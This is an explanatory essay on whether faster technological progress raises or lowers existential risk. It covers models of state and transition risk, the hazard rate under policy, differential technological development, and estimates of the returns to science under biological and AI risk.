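Suppose a burst of research puts the world ten years ahead of where it would have been. The world skips ten years of danger if it keeps that lead. If progress then slows until the world is back on its old path, it skips none of the danger and has only had more advanced technology for a while.

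The second case is a temporary jump in technology, which can raise or lower cumulative risk. The change equals the difference between the hazard rates with and without the jump, added up over the time it lasts. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numerical example, jumping ten years ahead in technology for one year would raise today's hazard rate by 22%, from 0.11% to 0.13%. After the peak of the existential risk Kuznets curve, the same jump would lower the hazard rate by about 4%, because a richer society would give up more consumption for safety.

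Many efforts to speed up science may produce only a temporary jump. Ord points out in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that someone else would usually have made a given discovery later. Making it early creates a lasting lead only if it also brings later discoveries forward. Otherwise, if the hazard rate is still rising with technology, the early discovery adds to cumulative risk.

### What policy adds

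Faster progress helps only if it leads to safer levels of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that, without policy, anyone who favoured acceleration would be acting on "blind hope" that the danger eventually recedes. Adding a planner who sets policy to their model strengthens the case for acceleration in two ways.

With γ above 1, the planner's growing sacrifices make cumulative risk finite. Faster growth then brings the rich, safe years forward.

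If the planner expects faster growth, the future is worth more, so it is worth giving up more consumption today to protect it. This can lower the hazard rate at a given level of technology even before anyone is richer.

In the numerical example, the second effect is zero today. Because utility has a ceiling, the value of the future is already about 70% of its maximum. Even if the planner expected limitless wealth and no danger from tomorrow onwards, the hazard rate the planner would tolerate today would fall only from 0.24% to 0.17% a year. That is above the actual rate of 0.11%, so the planner would still spend nothing on safety. Expectations affect the hazard rate only once the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety. From then on, a 1% rise in the value of the future lowers the hazard rate by 0.8%.

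### A ten-year leap forward

Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out what would happen if technology jumped by 22% today, the equivalent of ten years' growth, and then kept growing at 2% a year. Society would skip the hazard of the next ten years. With the hazard rate starting at 0.1% and rising by 2% a year, cumulative risk would fall by

0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt = 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.011.

Civilisation's chance of never destroying itself would therefore rise by a factor of e^0.011, or about 1.1%, from 65% to about 65.7%.

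The leap, though enormous, removes less than 3% of cumulative future risk. Safety measures that halved the hazard rate for the next 18 years would remove as much risk without any extra growth.

Real opportunities to advance progress are also far smaller. Ord suggests that moving the world ahead by a single year might take about a year's work by everyone alive, and that even an unusually good opportunity might gain only days. In the example, a lasting lead of one week would raise the chance of lasting survival by about one in 80,000.

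A permanent increase in the growth rate improves the chance of survival more, because it shortens the time spent at every later level of technology. If growth rose permanently from 2% to 2.2% a year, the chance of lasting survival would rise from 65% to nearly 68%, even before the planner adjusted policy.

The safety benefit of the ten-year leap also arrives late. Over the next 25 years, the leap would raise the chance of a catastrophe from about 3.4% to about 4%, because society would be closer to the peak. It would take roughly a century before the leap made a civilisation more likely to have survived. People alive today would get higher incomes from the leap but also bear more of the danger, while most of the gain in safety would go to their descendants.

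### Growth compared with patience

People who worry about the distant future often argue for a lower discount rate, as in the debate between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over climate policy. Growth can have a similar effect without changing anyone's values, since even an impatient society gives up more for safety as it becomes richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that permanently raising the level of technology by some percentage affects policy and survival much as lowering the discount rate by a similar percentage does.

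In their own example, though, patience lowers the hazard rate considerably more than growth does. In the long run, the value of the future is 1/(ρ(γ−1)), so halving the discount rate from 2% to 1% doubles that value and lowers the hazard rate at each date by 43%. Growth has a weaker effect because better technology also adds to the danger directly. Doubling the level of technology lowers the hazard rate by only 13%. To match the effect of halving the discount rate, technology would have to be 16 times as advanced, which would take almost 140 years at 2% growth.

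Greater patience is therefore the more effective way to improve safety, if it can be achieved. But ethical arguments may not persuade a whole society to halve its discount rate, while 2% annual growth doubles the level of technology every 35 years regardless of how much people care about their descendants.

### Whether stopping is fatal

If growth stops forever and the hazard rate stays constant, a catastrophe is inevitable, and the average wait for it is one divided by the hazard rate. That is 1,000 years at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and 10,000 years at 0.01%. The table compares the chance of survival in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example with that of two societies that stop growing.

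| Years from today | Keeps growing, as in the example | Stops today, at 0.11% a year | Stops at 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86% | 90% | 99% |
| 300 | 73% | 72% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 34% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 0.002% | 37% |

Even in the example, where growth is safer in the long run, a society that stopped growing today would be more likely than a growing one to survive to any date in the next 270 years or so.

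A temporary halt does much less harm than a permanent one. In the abstract of his first draft, Aschenbrenner warned that "even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail the future of humanity". In the later example, a ten-year pause would add about 0.011 to cumulative risk and lower the chance of lasting survival from 65% to 64.3%. That could still be a great loss if the future is vast, but the pause would fall far short of making catastrophe inevitable.

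Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard rate might be much lower at first, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers of the past century again. In their simulation, which starts in 1949, the cumulative existential risk over the 75 years up to the present is about 4%. If the world kept repeating those years, it would more likely than not have destroyed itself by the end of the seventeenth round, nearly 1,300 years later.

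The 2025 revision of their paper states the case against stopping most generally. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, the growth rate that minimises risk is positive "as long as there is any state risk at all". This doesn't support the post author's conclusion that slowing progress usually makes civilisation less safe, because a growth rate can be positive and still be lower than today's. The revision's abstract goes further, saying that the safest rate "may easily be high", but how high depends partly on the dangers of discovery itself.

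It is also doubtful that the hazard rate would stay constant after growth stopped. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post, warns against assuming that a society would stop changing if its technology did. The post describes the choice between progress and stasis as one between two sets of risks, and calls the balance debatable. The hazard rate could rise if institutions decayed, for instance, or fall if people kept working on safety.

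### If the worst danger lies ahead

Stopping growth looks more attractive if risk is low today but would peak at a high level. A reader, riceissa, raised this objection in a November 2019 comment on Aschenbrenner's forum post. Riceissa later quantified it, starting from Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) of a roughly 19% chance of man-made existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. After removing the risks from AI and unforeseen technologies and reducing the risk from engineered pandemics, riceissa estimated a risk of 0.3% to 4% a century if growth stopped now.

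Trammell replied that Ord's figure covers a whole century and mostly reflects technologies that do not exist yet. He guessed that if today's hazard rate is about 1% a century, most of it comes from existing dangers such as nuclear weapons and the unstable climate. Ending research would then lower the rate only to around 0.8%.

The reply shows that stopping would not make the hazard rate plunge, but it doesn't answer the objection. At 0.8% a century, a society that stopped would take about 2,800 years to accumulate the risk that Ord estimates for the next hundred, rounded to 20%. Someone who cares about the next thousand years would therefore have good reason to stop, while someone who cares about the next million would have reason to continue if lasting safety really does lie beyond the peak.

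A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* described the same predicament as standing at the foot of a "risk mountain" that it might be better not to climb. This objection supports stopping before the climb, or spending more on safety to lower the peak. It doesn't support climbing slowly, because under state risk a society that moves at half the speed spends twice as long at every height.

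If γ is below 1, growth may never make society safe. In that case catastrophe is certain at any speed of growth, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that acceleration can shorten civilisation's expected life. With γ at 0.5 and the example's other values, the hazard rate of a growing society settles at 0.5% a year, which implies catastrophe after 200 years on average. A society that stopped growing when its hazard rate was 0.1% could expect to last 1,000 years. American wage studies of the value of a statistical life imply a γ of 0.5 or less, so this case deserves to be taken seriously.

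### Whether advancing progress is good overall

Besides lengthening the future, progress adds value by improving life in the meantime. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks whether it would be good for every kind of progress to come a year sooner. He adds up the value of each year until humanity's end, weighting all years equally.

If humanity will end on a fixed date, for example when the sun burns out, an advance of one year replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final quality. The gain is

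final year's value − present year's value.

If speeding up progress by a year also brings humanity's end forward by a year, perhaps because some future invention is bound to kill everyone, humanity loses a year like the present one and gets nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

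Ord does not try to settle which kind of end is more likely. He notes that if the final years are ten times as good as present ones, a 10% chance of a fixed end date is enough for the expected gain to match the expected loss. He also says his analysis does not undermine the argument that progress is better than stasis.

State risk is a third possibility. Progress doesn't bring a fixed amount of danger forward in this case, because the world skips some of the danger altogether. Ord acknowledges that this can make an advance worthwhile even if all later risk arrives sooner. For an advance of one year, the gain is roughly

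hazard rate × expected value of the whole future − present year's value.

At a hazard rate of 0.1%, the advance is worthwhile if the expected future is worth more than a thousand years like the present. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example easily meets this condition. In it, civilisation has a 65% chance of never destroying itself, and the natural hazard rate is below one in 870,000 a year, so the expected future is more than 500,000 years long. If those years are at least as good as today's, skipping one year of danger gains the equivalent of over 500 years like the present and loses one. A civilisation likely to destroy itself within a few centuries might not meet the condition, unless its later years were much better than ours.

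Which case applies also affects how progress compares with direct work on safety. Ord calculates that if the end date is fixed, a one-year advance for a species that would otherwise last a million years is worth roughly as much as improving its chance of surviving near-term dangers by one part in a million. He thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve. But under a state risk of 0.1% a year, the one-year advance would itself improve the chance of survival by one part in a thousand.

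## Faster progress when new technologies are the danger

A transition risk comes from developing or introducing a new technology. Some physicists feared one such risk, that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and that danger was over within moments. The nuclear arsenals that followed are a state risk. The EA Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and gives "step risk" as another name for transition risk.

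Faster progress shortens a society's exposure to state risk, but it does not obviously reduce transition risk, because the society still carries out every dangerous experiment along the way.

### Drawing balls from an urn

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one so far by luck, not by careful policy, and he points out that we cannot un-invent a technology.

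Nuclear weapons turned out to be a grey ball, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail, since other scientists would soon make the same discovery. Governments might then confiscate glass and batteries and watch everyone closely, but Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed anyway.

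Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world acquires far stronger policing and global governance than it has now. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population or an equally severe economic collapse, which is well short of an existential catastrophe.

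Discovering an easy way to make nuclear weapons would not itself hurt anybody. The danger would begin afterwards and last until someone found a defence, so a society in that position would want to find one quickly. Speed makes no difference only for pure transition risks, where each new technology carries all of its risk at the moment of discovery. For example, if a thousand experiments each have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving all of them is about 90%, whether they take ten years or ten thousand.

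### When a rich society should stop

In *Life and Growth*, Jones asks how long people should go on taking such risks. In his first model, which he calls "Russian roulette", each generation lives for one period and chooses whether to do research. Research kills them with probability π and otherwise raises their consumption by a proportion ḡ. If they do no research, they are safe and their consumption stays the same.

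Research is worthwhile if the likely gain in consumption outweighs the chance of losing everything. For small gains the condition is

ḡ > π/(1 − π) × v(c),

where v(c) is the relative value of a life-year, here applied to one period of life. Since ḡ and π are constant, the decision depends on whether v rises as people grow richer. If γ is below 1, v levels off, and research that is worthwhile at that level remains so for ever. If γ is 1 or more, v rises without limit and research eventually stops.

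Suppose that each year's research raises consumption by 2% and carries a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. People should then stop doing research when a year of life becomes worth about 20 years of consumption. In the table, each period is one year and v again starts at 6.

| Curvature, γ | Consumption at which research stops (today = 1) | Years until then | Chance of surviving until then |
|---|---|---|---|
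| 5/6 | Never stops | – | None |
| 1 | About 1 million | 700 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 32 | 175 | 84% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 55 | 95% |

Counting a person's whole remaining life instead of a single year would barely change the stopping point. A successful idea raises consumption in every remaining year, and a disaster takes all of those years away, so the gain and the loss grow by about the same proportion.

When γ equals 1, society has a better chance of survival here than under state risk, where catastrophe was eventually certain. In Jones's model, people with the same utility function eventually stop all research, which immediately eliminates the danger. But they take so long to stop that half of such societies would destroy themselves first.

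Stopping research is the only safety measure in the model. Jones regards this as its main limitation, because research has also made life safer through vaccines, anti-lock brakes and autopilots.

### Scientists who turn to saving lives

Jones's fuller model has two kinds of ideas. One kind raises consumption and the other lowers the death rate. The planner divides both scientists and workers between the two sectors. A 1% increase in life-saving goods per person lowers the death rate by b percent. (Jones writes β for this, but it concerns ordinary deaths and is not the safety elasticity.)

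The best division of scientists and workers between saving lives and making consumption goods depends on the death rate multiplied by the relative value of a life. As society develops, the death rate falls, leaving fewer deaths to prevent, but each life becomes more valuable. If γ is above 1 + b, the value of life rises faster than the death rate falls, so the planner moves an ever larger share of scientists and workers into saving lives, and the share in the consumption sector shrinks toward zero. If γ is below 1 + b, the planner moves them toward making consumption goods instead.

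In the first case, consumption still grows, but more slowly than it could. The gap depends partly on r, which measures how much a larger population raises output per worker. With r at 1 and b at 0.25, if consumption could grow by 2% a year, it grows by 1.5% when γ is 1.5 and by 1% when γ is 2. Total output per person still grows at the full rate in the long run, because it includes life-saving goods.

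In the roulette model, the death rate depends on how fast the economy grows, so growth stops completely because that is the only way to preserve life. In the fuller model, the death rate depends on how much life-saving technology society already has and uses. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* concludes that growth in this model is not harmful in itself. Growth is less valuable than safety, and the two compete for researchers.

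Jones estimates b by comparing American death rates, which fell by 1.2% a year between 1960 and 2007, with health spending, which rose by 4.1% a year after inflation. This gives about 0.29, which is probably too high because other things also reduced mortality. His earlier work with Robert Hall put the figure between 0.10 and 0.25. The threshold for γ is therefore between 1.1 and 1.3. Freeman and Groom's figure of 1.25 for γ falls within that range, so we can't tell whether γ is above or below the threshold.

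Research has moved in the direction Jones describes. The share of American research spending that goes to health rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007. Across eight rich countries, it rose from about 9% in 1991 to 16% in 2006. Medical equipment and drugs accounted for about 4% of American patents in 1963 and over 13% in 1999. Jones warns that researchers may have been following health spending that was rising for other reasons. The figures also mostly concern diseases that kill people one at a time, so they are weak evidence of whether scientists will turn to preventing the end of civilisation.

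### How danger responds to speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner bring transition risk into their own model by letting the hazard rate depend on how fast technology advances:

δ = δ̄ A^α Ȧ^ζ x^β.

The only new part is Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of progress and ζ is the percentage by which the hazard rate rises when Ȧ rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. When ζ is 0, speed does not affect the hazard rate and the formula describes state risk alone.

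Ignore policy for now by holding x fixed. The risk at each level of technology is still the hazard rate multiplied by 1/Ȧ, so it is now proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1). Doubling the speed has these effects:

| ζ | Hazard rate per year | Time at each level | Risk at each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Halves | Falls by 50% |
| 0.5 | Rises by 41% | Halves | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | Doubles | Halves | Unchanged |
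| 2 | Quadruples | Halves | Doubles |

Acceleration thus lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. A value below 1 might describe a laboratory whose risk of leaks depends more on how long it stays open than on how much work it does. At 1, each experiment carries its own fixed risk, as in Jones's roulette. A value above 1 means that experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another, which could happen if the first result would have warned scientists not to attempt the second.

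At a ζ of 1, only stopping for good reduces the risk, because a society that slows down still reaches every later technology and takes every risk on the way. Gan models the danger of training more capable AI systems in this way, as a fixed hazard for each unit of capability gained, and adds a monthly hazard from the systems already running. Slowing down prolongs exposure to the running systems without reducing the hazard from training, and a pause avoids the training hazard only while it lasts. In Gan's model, delay is valuable only if safety research makes good use of the extra time.

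### How policy changes the threshold

A planner who sees danger rising with the speed of development will give up more consumption for safety. In the running example, β is 2 and γ is 1.5. Here ζ is 1, and α is lowered from 1 to 0 to keep the original path of the hazard rate the same. If development briefly doubled in speed after the planner had begun spending on safety, the hazard rate would double without a response. The planner instead cuts consumption by 24%, which limits the rise to 15%. Because society also spends half as long at each level of technology, the risk at each level falls by 43%.

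In general, once the planner has responded, the hazard rate at a given level of technology is proportional to

Ȧ^(ζ(γ−1)/(β+γ−1)).

In the example the exponent is 0.2ζ, so the response removes four-fifths of the effect of speed. Acceleration lowers risk as long as the exponent is below 1, which means that

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

The threshold is 5 in the example, but it would be 9 with γ at 1.25 and 3 with γ at 2. It falls as γ rises, even though a high γ makes rich people care more about safety. This is because, with a high γ, even a small cut in consumption makes the rest much more valuable, so the planner cuts less when the danger suddenly increases.

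For people to survive without driving their consumption toward zero, β must now be greater than α + ζ. With β at 2, ζ could reach 5 only if α were below −3, which would mean that later technologies were far less dangerous to introduce than earlier ones. If α is −1 or higher, ζ has to be below 3, so safety measures would stop keeping up with the danger well before ζ reached 5, the threshold at which speed itself becomes the problem.

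The higher threshold also applies only after the planner has begun to give up consumption, which is about 25 years away in the running example. Until then the threshold is 1, as it is without any policy. It stays at 1 for a real society that does not adjust its safety measures when research speeds up.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove the result only for brief accelerations. A longer one also changes the value of the future, and under transition risk it is unclear whether that value rises or falls. Faster development brings danger immediately, while the extra consumption comes later. If a society valued its future less as a result, it would spend less on safety.

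### One safeguard for many experiments

The favourable result depends on the assumption that a single safety effort protects against every experiment under way, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call nonrivalry. Suppose halving the risk from an experiment means giving up half of consumption while it runs. Two experiments in successive years would then require two years of sacrifice, but one year would be enough if both ran in the same year.

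Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens works roughly like this, because the same network can detect a leak from any laboratory in the area. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, so running two experiments at once doubles that year's equipment costs and saves nothing overall.

When safeguards must be bought separately for each experiment, faster experimentation can lead the planner to buy less protection for each one. Paying for two sets of equipment in one year leaves people with less to consume that year than if they had spread the cost over two, so each further pound spent on safety is a greater sacrifice. With ζ at 1, acceleration would raise cumulative risk instead of lowering it.

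Bostrom's proposals include safeguards of both types. He thinks a general defence against black balls would require worldwide real-time surveillance. This could guard against many inventions at once, but it would mean giving up a lot of privacy as well as consumption. Background checks on laboratory staff are much less drastic, but their cost rises with the number of staff.

Bostrom notes that a surveillance system might have to be in place before the dangerous invention arrives, but in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, safety responds immediately to the speed of development. If a protective system takes ten years to build, a sudden acceleration could bring the invention before the system is ready, and the planner's willingness to pay would come too late to help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not present their formula as a thorough study of transition risk, and they think there are probably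 other plausible models in which policy would not favour acceleration.

### The growth rate with the least risk

The real world contains both transition risk and state risk. In a passage from the December 2025 revision quoted by 2PM, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the case where the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, so that doubling the rate of experimentation more than doubles the danger it adds each year. Faster growth then raises transition risk and lowers state risk. The safest growth rate may be an intermediate one, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

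Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in the revision's abstract that when progress is slower than the safest rate, speeding up would both raise consumption and lower cumulative risk. Society faces a trade-off between the two only above that rate.

An invented example, which does not come from their paper, shows how the balance works. Suppose that technology grows at a rate g and that the hazard rate per year is

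0.0005 + 1.25g².

The first term is state risk and the second is transition risk, with ζ = 2. At 2% growth, each is 0.05% a year. We can compare growth rates by adding up the risk society runs while technology becomes e (about 2.7) times as advanced. This takes 1/g years, so the total risk is 0.0005/g + 1.25g.

| Growth rate | Years to become e times as advanced | State risk | Transition risk | Total | Total with a quarter of the state risk |
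|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | 10% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 5% | 1.25% | 6.25% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 50 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 3.1% |
| 4% | 25 | 1.25% | 5% | 6.25% | 5.3% |

The safest rate is 2%, and rates of 1% and 4% are equally dangerous. If existing technology were only a quarter as dangerous, the safest rate would be 1%. If it were a hundredth as dangerous, the safest rate would be 0.2%. Technology would then take about 350 years to double, so the safest rate can be positive and still very close to stagnation.

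With a hazard rate of this form and no policy response, a small acceleration from society's current pace lowers risk if state risk makes up more than (ζ − 1)/ζ of today's hazard rate. This threshold is a third if ζ is 1.5, half if ζ is 2 and two-thirds if ζ is 3.

Trammell guesses that ending research would lower today's hazard rate from 1% a century to around 0.8%, which would make state risk 80% of the total. Acceleration would then be safer unless ζ were above 5. Bostrom's view of AI suggests the opposite. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of his 2014 book, he thought the risk of waiting in a world without advanced AI was low compared with the risk of introducing it, and largely for this reason he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable.

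Bostrom's conclusion requires both that state risk be low and that haste make introducing AI more dangerous, for example by leaving less time to prepare. If introducing AI carried the same risk at any speed, delay would bring no gain and would add a little state risk. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of today's danger comes from existing technology and partly about ζ, which nobody has measured.

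### Whether stopping is safest

Stopping research completely is sure to be the safest choice only if existing technology is harmless, because any constant yearly risk of disaster is eventually fatal. Jones's roulette model assumes existing technology is harmless, since people in the model who do no research face no risk of disaster.

Growing is not always safer than stopping. In the invented example, suppose that lasting safety begins once technology is about 150 times as advanced as today. A society growing at 2% a year would reach that level in 250 years, with a 78% chance of surviving until then. A society that stopped growing at the start would have an 88% chance of surviving the same period, but its chance would fall to 78% after 500 years and 8% after 5,000, while the growing society's would stay at 78%. If no level of technology were safe, the growing society would face a hazard rate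 of 0.1% a year for ever and the stopped one only 0.05%, so stopping would double civilisation's life expectancy.

In Jones's model, a background danger, such as an existing nuclear arsenal, would not affect people's decision about whether to do research, because it threatens each generation equally either way. They would stop research at the same level of consumption as they would without the danger, and every later generation would inherit it.

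## Speeding up some technologies and not others

Faster progress is sure to lower state risk only if everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together. Efforts to promote growth rarely speed up everything at once. A government that doubles its biology budget will get discoveries sooner, but this will not help diplomats agree on a biological weapons treaty any faster.

### Safety that improves with the calendar

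Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much this matters with a short counterexample. The hazard rate is

δ = Ax,

where A is the level of technology. In this formula x is a safety factor instead of the consumed share. It represents policies and tools that get better as time passes, however fast technology advances. At time t it is

x = (1 + t)^(−2).

If technology grows like (1 + t)^k, cumulative risk is

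X = ∫₀^∞ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt.

Cumulative risk equals 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1 and is infinite if k is 1 or more. Raising k from 0.5 to 1.5 therefore takes cumulative risk from 2 to infinity, so a civilisation that might have lasted for ever becomes certain to destroy itself.

The table gives numerical examples of this, with t in centuries and an initial hazard rate of 0.1% a year. In the last column, safety speeds up too, so x depends only on the level that technology has reached.

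| Chance of surviving | Slow technology (k = 0.5) | Fast technology (k = 1.5), safety follows the calendar | Fast technology, safety keeps pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 94% | 92% | 97% |
| 1,000 years | 87% | 63% | 97% |
| 10,000 years | 84% | 16% | 97% |
| For ever | 82% | 0% | 97% |

The same thing can happen when technology grows exponentially. Suppose that today's hazard rate is 0.1% a year, that advancing technology raises it by 2% a year, and that the passage of time lowers it by 3% a year. The hazard rate then falls by 1% a year, and civilisation has a 90% chance of never destroying itself. If faster technological growth raised the hazard rate by 2.9% a year instead, the chance would be 37%, and at 3% it would be zero. A single leap forward in technology would also do harm. Ten extra years' worth of technology would raise the hazard rate by 22% at every later date, whereas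 the same leap improved the odds of survival in the running example.

The counterexample is an extreme case, because safety does not respond to technology at all. The planner is at the other extreme and tightens safety measures as soon as technology makes them worthwhile. Real policy may fall short of the planner's, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing down would help only if the shortfall were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the safety that wealth brings.

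### Which safety work money can hurry

Some safety work, such as a trial that must follow patients for ten years, takes a long time however rich a society is. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) note in *Technology Speed Limits* that governments need time to put policies and legal rules into effect, and that some side effects appear only after a technology has been around for a while.

Some research speeds up when it gets more funding. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) gives examples from medicine. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases received large budget increases in the 1980s, after AIDS appeared, and again in the 2000s, when the government feared bioterrorism. In 2020, researchers began even more clinical trials for Covid-19 than its potential death toll would have predicted, and about 5% of academic papers published after May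 of that year were about the disease. But AIDS and Covid-19 had already killed many people by the time the money came. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody to respond, so a surge in research would help only if a smaller disaster or a credible warning came first.

AI safety research may be of both types. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models AI development and assumes that safety knowledge builds up at a constant rate if the share of computing power devoted to it stays the same. Quadrupling that share makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. In one example, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64%.

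A pause in AI development prolongs exposure to the systems already running, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much safety research achieves in the meantime. Suppose that the hazard still to come adds up to 0.5 and that running systems contribute 0.01 a month. If safety knowledge builds up at the rate in the example, a one-year pause would add about 0.07 to cumulative risk and remove 0.32 from the hazard still to come. If running systems contributed 0.05 a month, the pause would add 0.37, more than it removes. In the model, the productivity of safety research can also change with the capability of AI systems. If more capable systems would make safety research much more productive, a pause gives up some of that gain.

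### Differential technological development

If technologies differ in how they affect risk, society may do better to change their order than their overall speed. Bostrom proposed this in 2002 under the name differential technological development. He thought a complete ban on a feasible and profitable technology would almost certainly fail, but people could influence how soon each technology arrives and which comes first. He argued that they should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. The forum's entry on *Differential progress* explains that he offered this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

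The order in which technologies arrive matters. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a complete defence against it in 30, with a hazard rate of 1% a year in between.

| What speeds up | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 30 | 18% |
| Both, to twice the speed | Year 5 | Year 15 | 10% |
| Only the dangerous technology | Year 5 | Year 30 | 22% |
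| Only the defence | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5% |

Doubling the speed of everything is better than doing nothing, as the argument about state risk implies, but speeding up the defence alone is better still. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that this may be possible in practice. They write that supporting vaccines while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

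Bostrom's 2019 version of the idea, which the introductory post *Differential technological development* quotes, singles out technologies that raise existential risk and includes defences against natural dangers. "Differential progress" extends the principle from technology to anything else that affects risk, which could include better institutions. Other writers distinguish three kinds of technology worth advancing. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, protects people from a threat, a safety technology makes a risky product less dangerous, and a substitute does the same job without the risk. Jones's planner does something similar by moving scientists into saving lives as people grow richer.

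Gan's model compares speeding up safety research with slowing down capability research. An AI company can take computing power for safety research from its customers, which leaves new capabilities on schedule, or from capability research, which delays them. With a moderate limit on how much service customers may lose, taking it only from customers reduces the risk almost as much as the best policy tested that also slows capability research, with a difference of less than one percentage point. But if capability research already uses more than about 64% of the company's computing power, taking it from there requires a smaller sacrifice than taking it from customers. A company that devotes that much to capabilities should therefore slow them down as well.

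### Telling dangerous technologies from protective ones

In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could sort technologies in this way. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together, he wrote, that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs." He pointed to military secrecy, which he thought could separate a field from open science for perhaps five years. Clancy, who quotes him, replies that a few years' delay could be valuable if advanced AI is about to change the situation anyway. In the invented example, delaying the dangerous technology by five years would cut the chance of catastrophe from 18% to 14%.

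AI illustrates the difficulty, because it could help people both design pathogens and detect new ones. Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. Gan notes that an outsider would find it easier to tell whether a company is training a model or serving customers than whether it is doing safety research or capability research.

A comment on the forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* lists further objections from the post. The effects of technologies are hard to predict, and the people who would steer them have motives besides improving the world. The commenter doubts that these problems justify developing technology as fast as possible. They do make it risky to steer technologies whose effects are unclear, but a vaccine against a known virus is a much easier case than a general advance in biology. The post *Differential technology development preprint on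 the concept*, which announces a paper on the subject, is similarly moderate. It finds that predicting a technology's effects and changing its timing are both "sometimes viable", and that intervening can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

### The returns to faster science

When nobody can separate the dangerous discoveries from the rest, a funder has to decide whether faster science is good on balance. Clancy, then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, studied this choice for biology. He compared a world where science continues as normal with one where it stops for a year.

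In Clancy's model, a year of science eventually raises everyone's income by 0.25% and helps people live longer. These benefits take 74 years to reach the average person: 20 for a discovery to become a technology and 54 for the technology to spread around the world. The same year of science lets small groups engineer deadly viruses a year sooner. Clancy expects them to gain this ability in about 15 years, and from then on everyone faces an extra risk of death, d, every year.

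He introduces the calculation with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. An extra year of danger threatens both lives, because a child who dies will never have children. The cost is therefore 2d lifetimes. Only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit. Clancy uses logarithmic utility and values a year of life at two years of consumption, so 0.25% more income improves a lifetime by 0.125%. Longer life adds another 0.261%. Science breaks even when

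2d = 0.125% + 0.261%,

which makes d about 0.19% a year. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, as for the average American in Jones's work, the income gain would improve a lifetime by only 0.04%, and the break-even risk would fall to 0.15%. It falls no further than 0.13% however highly people value life, because science itself saves lives.

Clancy takes his estimates of the danger from a forecasting tournament on existential risk. The participants included 89 superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term predictions, and 14 experts on biological threats. The typical superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The typical expert gave about 10%. From these and other answers, Clancy derives an extra annual risk of death of 0.0021% using the superforecasters' estimates and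 0.0385% using the experts'. He compares the first to a Covid-19 pandemic every 48 years and the second to one every two and a half years.

The next table shows the return on a dollar spent on science as a multiple of the benefit from giving that dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| | Simple model | Model with more realistic health |
|---|---|---|
| No extra danger | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters' estimate | 326 | 68 |
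| Experts' estimate | 239 | 48 |
| Extra yearly risk of death at which science stops paying | 0.15% | 0.13% |

The simple model gives higher returns because in it a small improvement in health permanently raises population growth. Clancy prefers the realistic version, in which gains in life expectancy gradually run out. Even in that version, the danger would have to be more than three times as large as the experts expect to outweigh the benefits.

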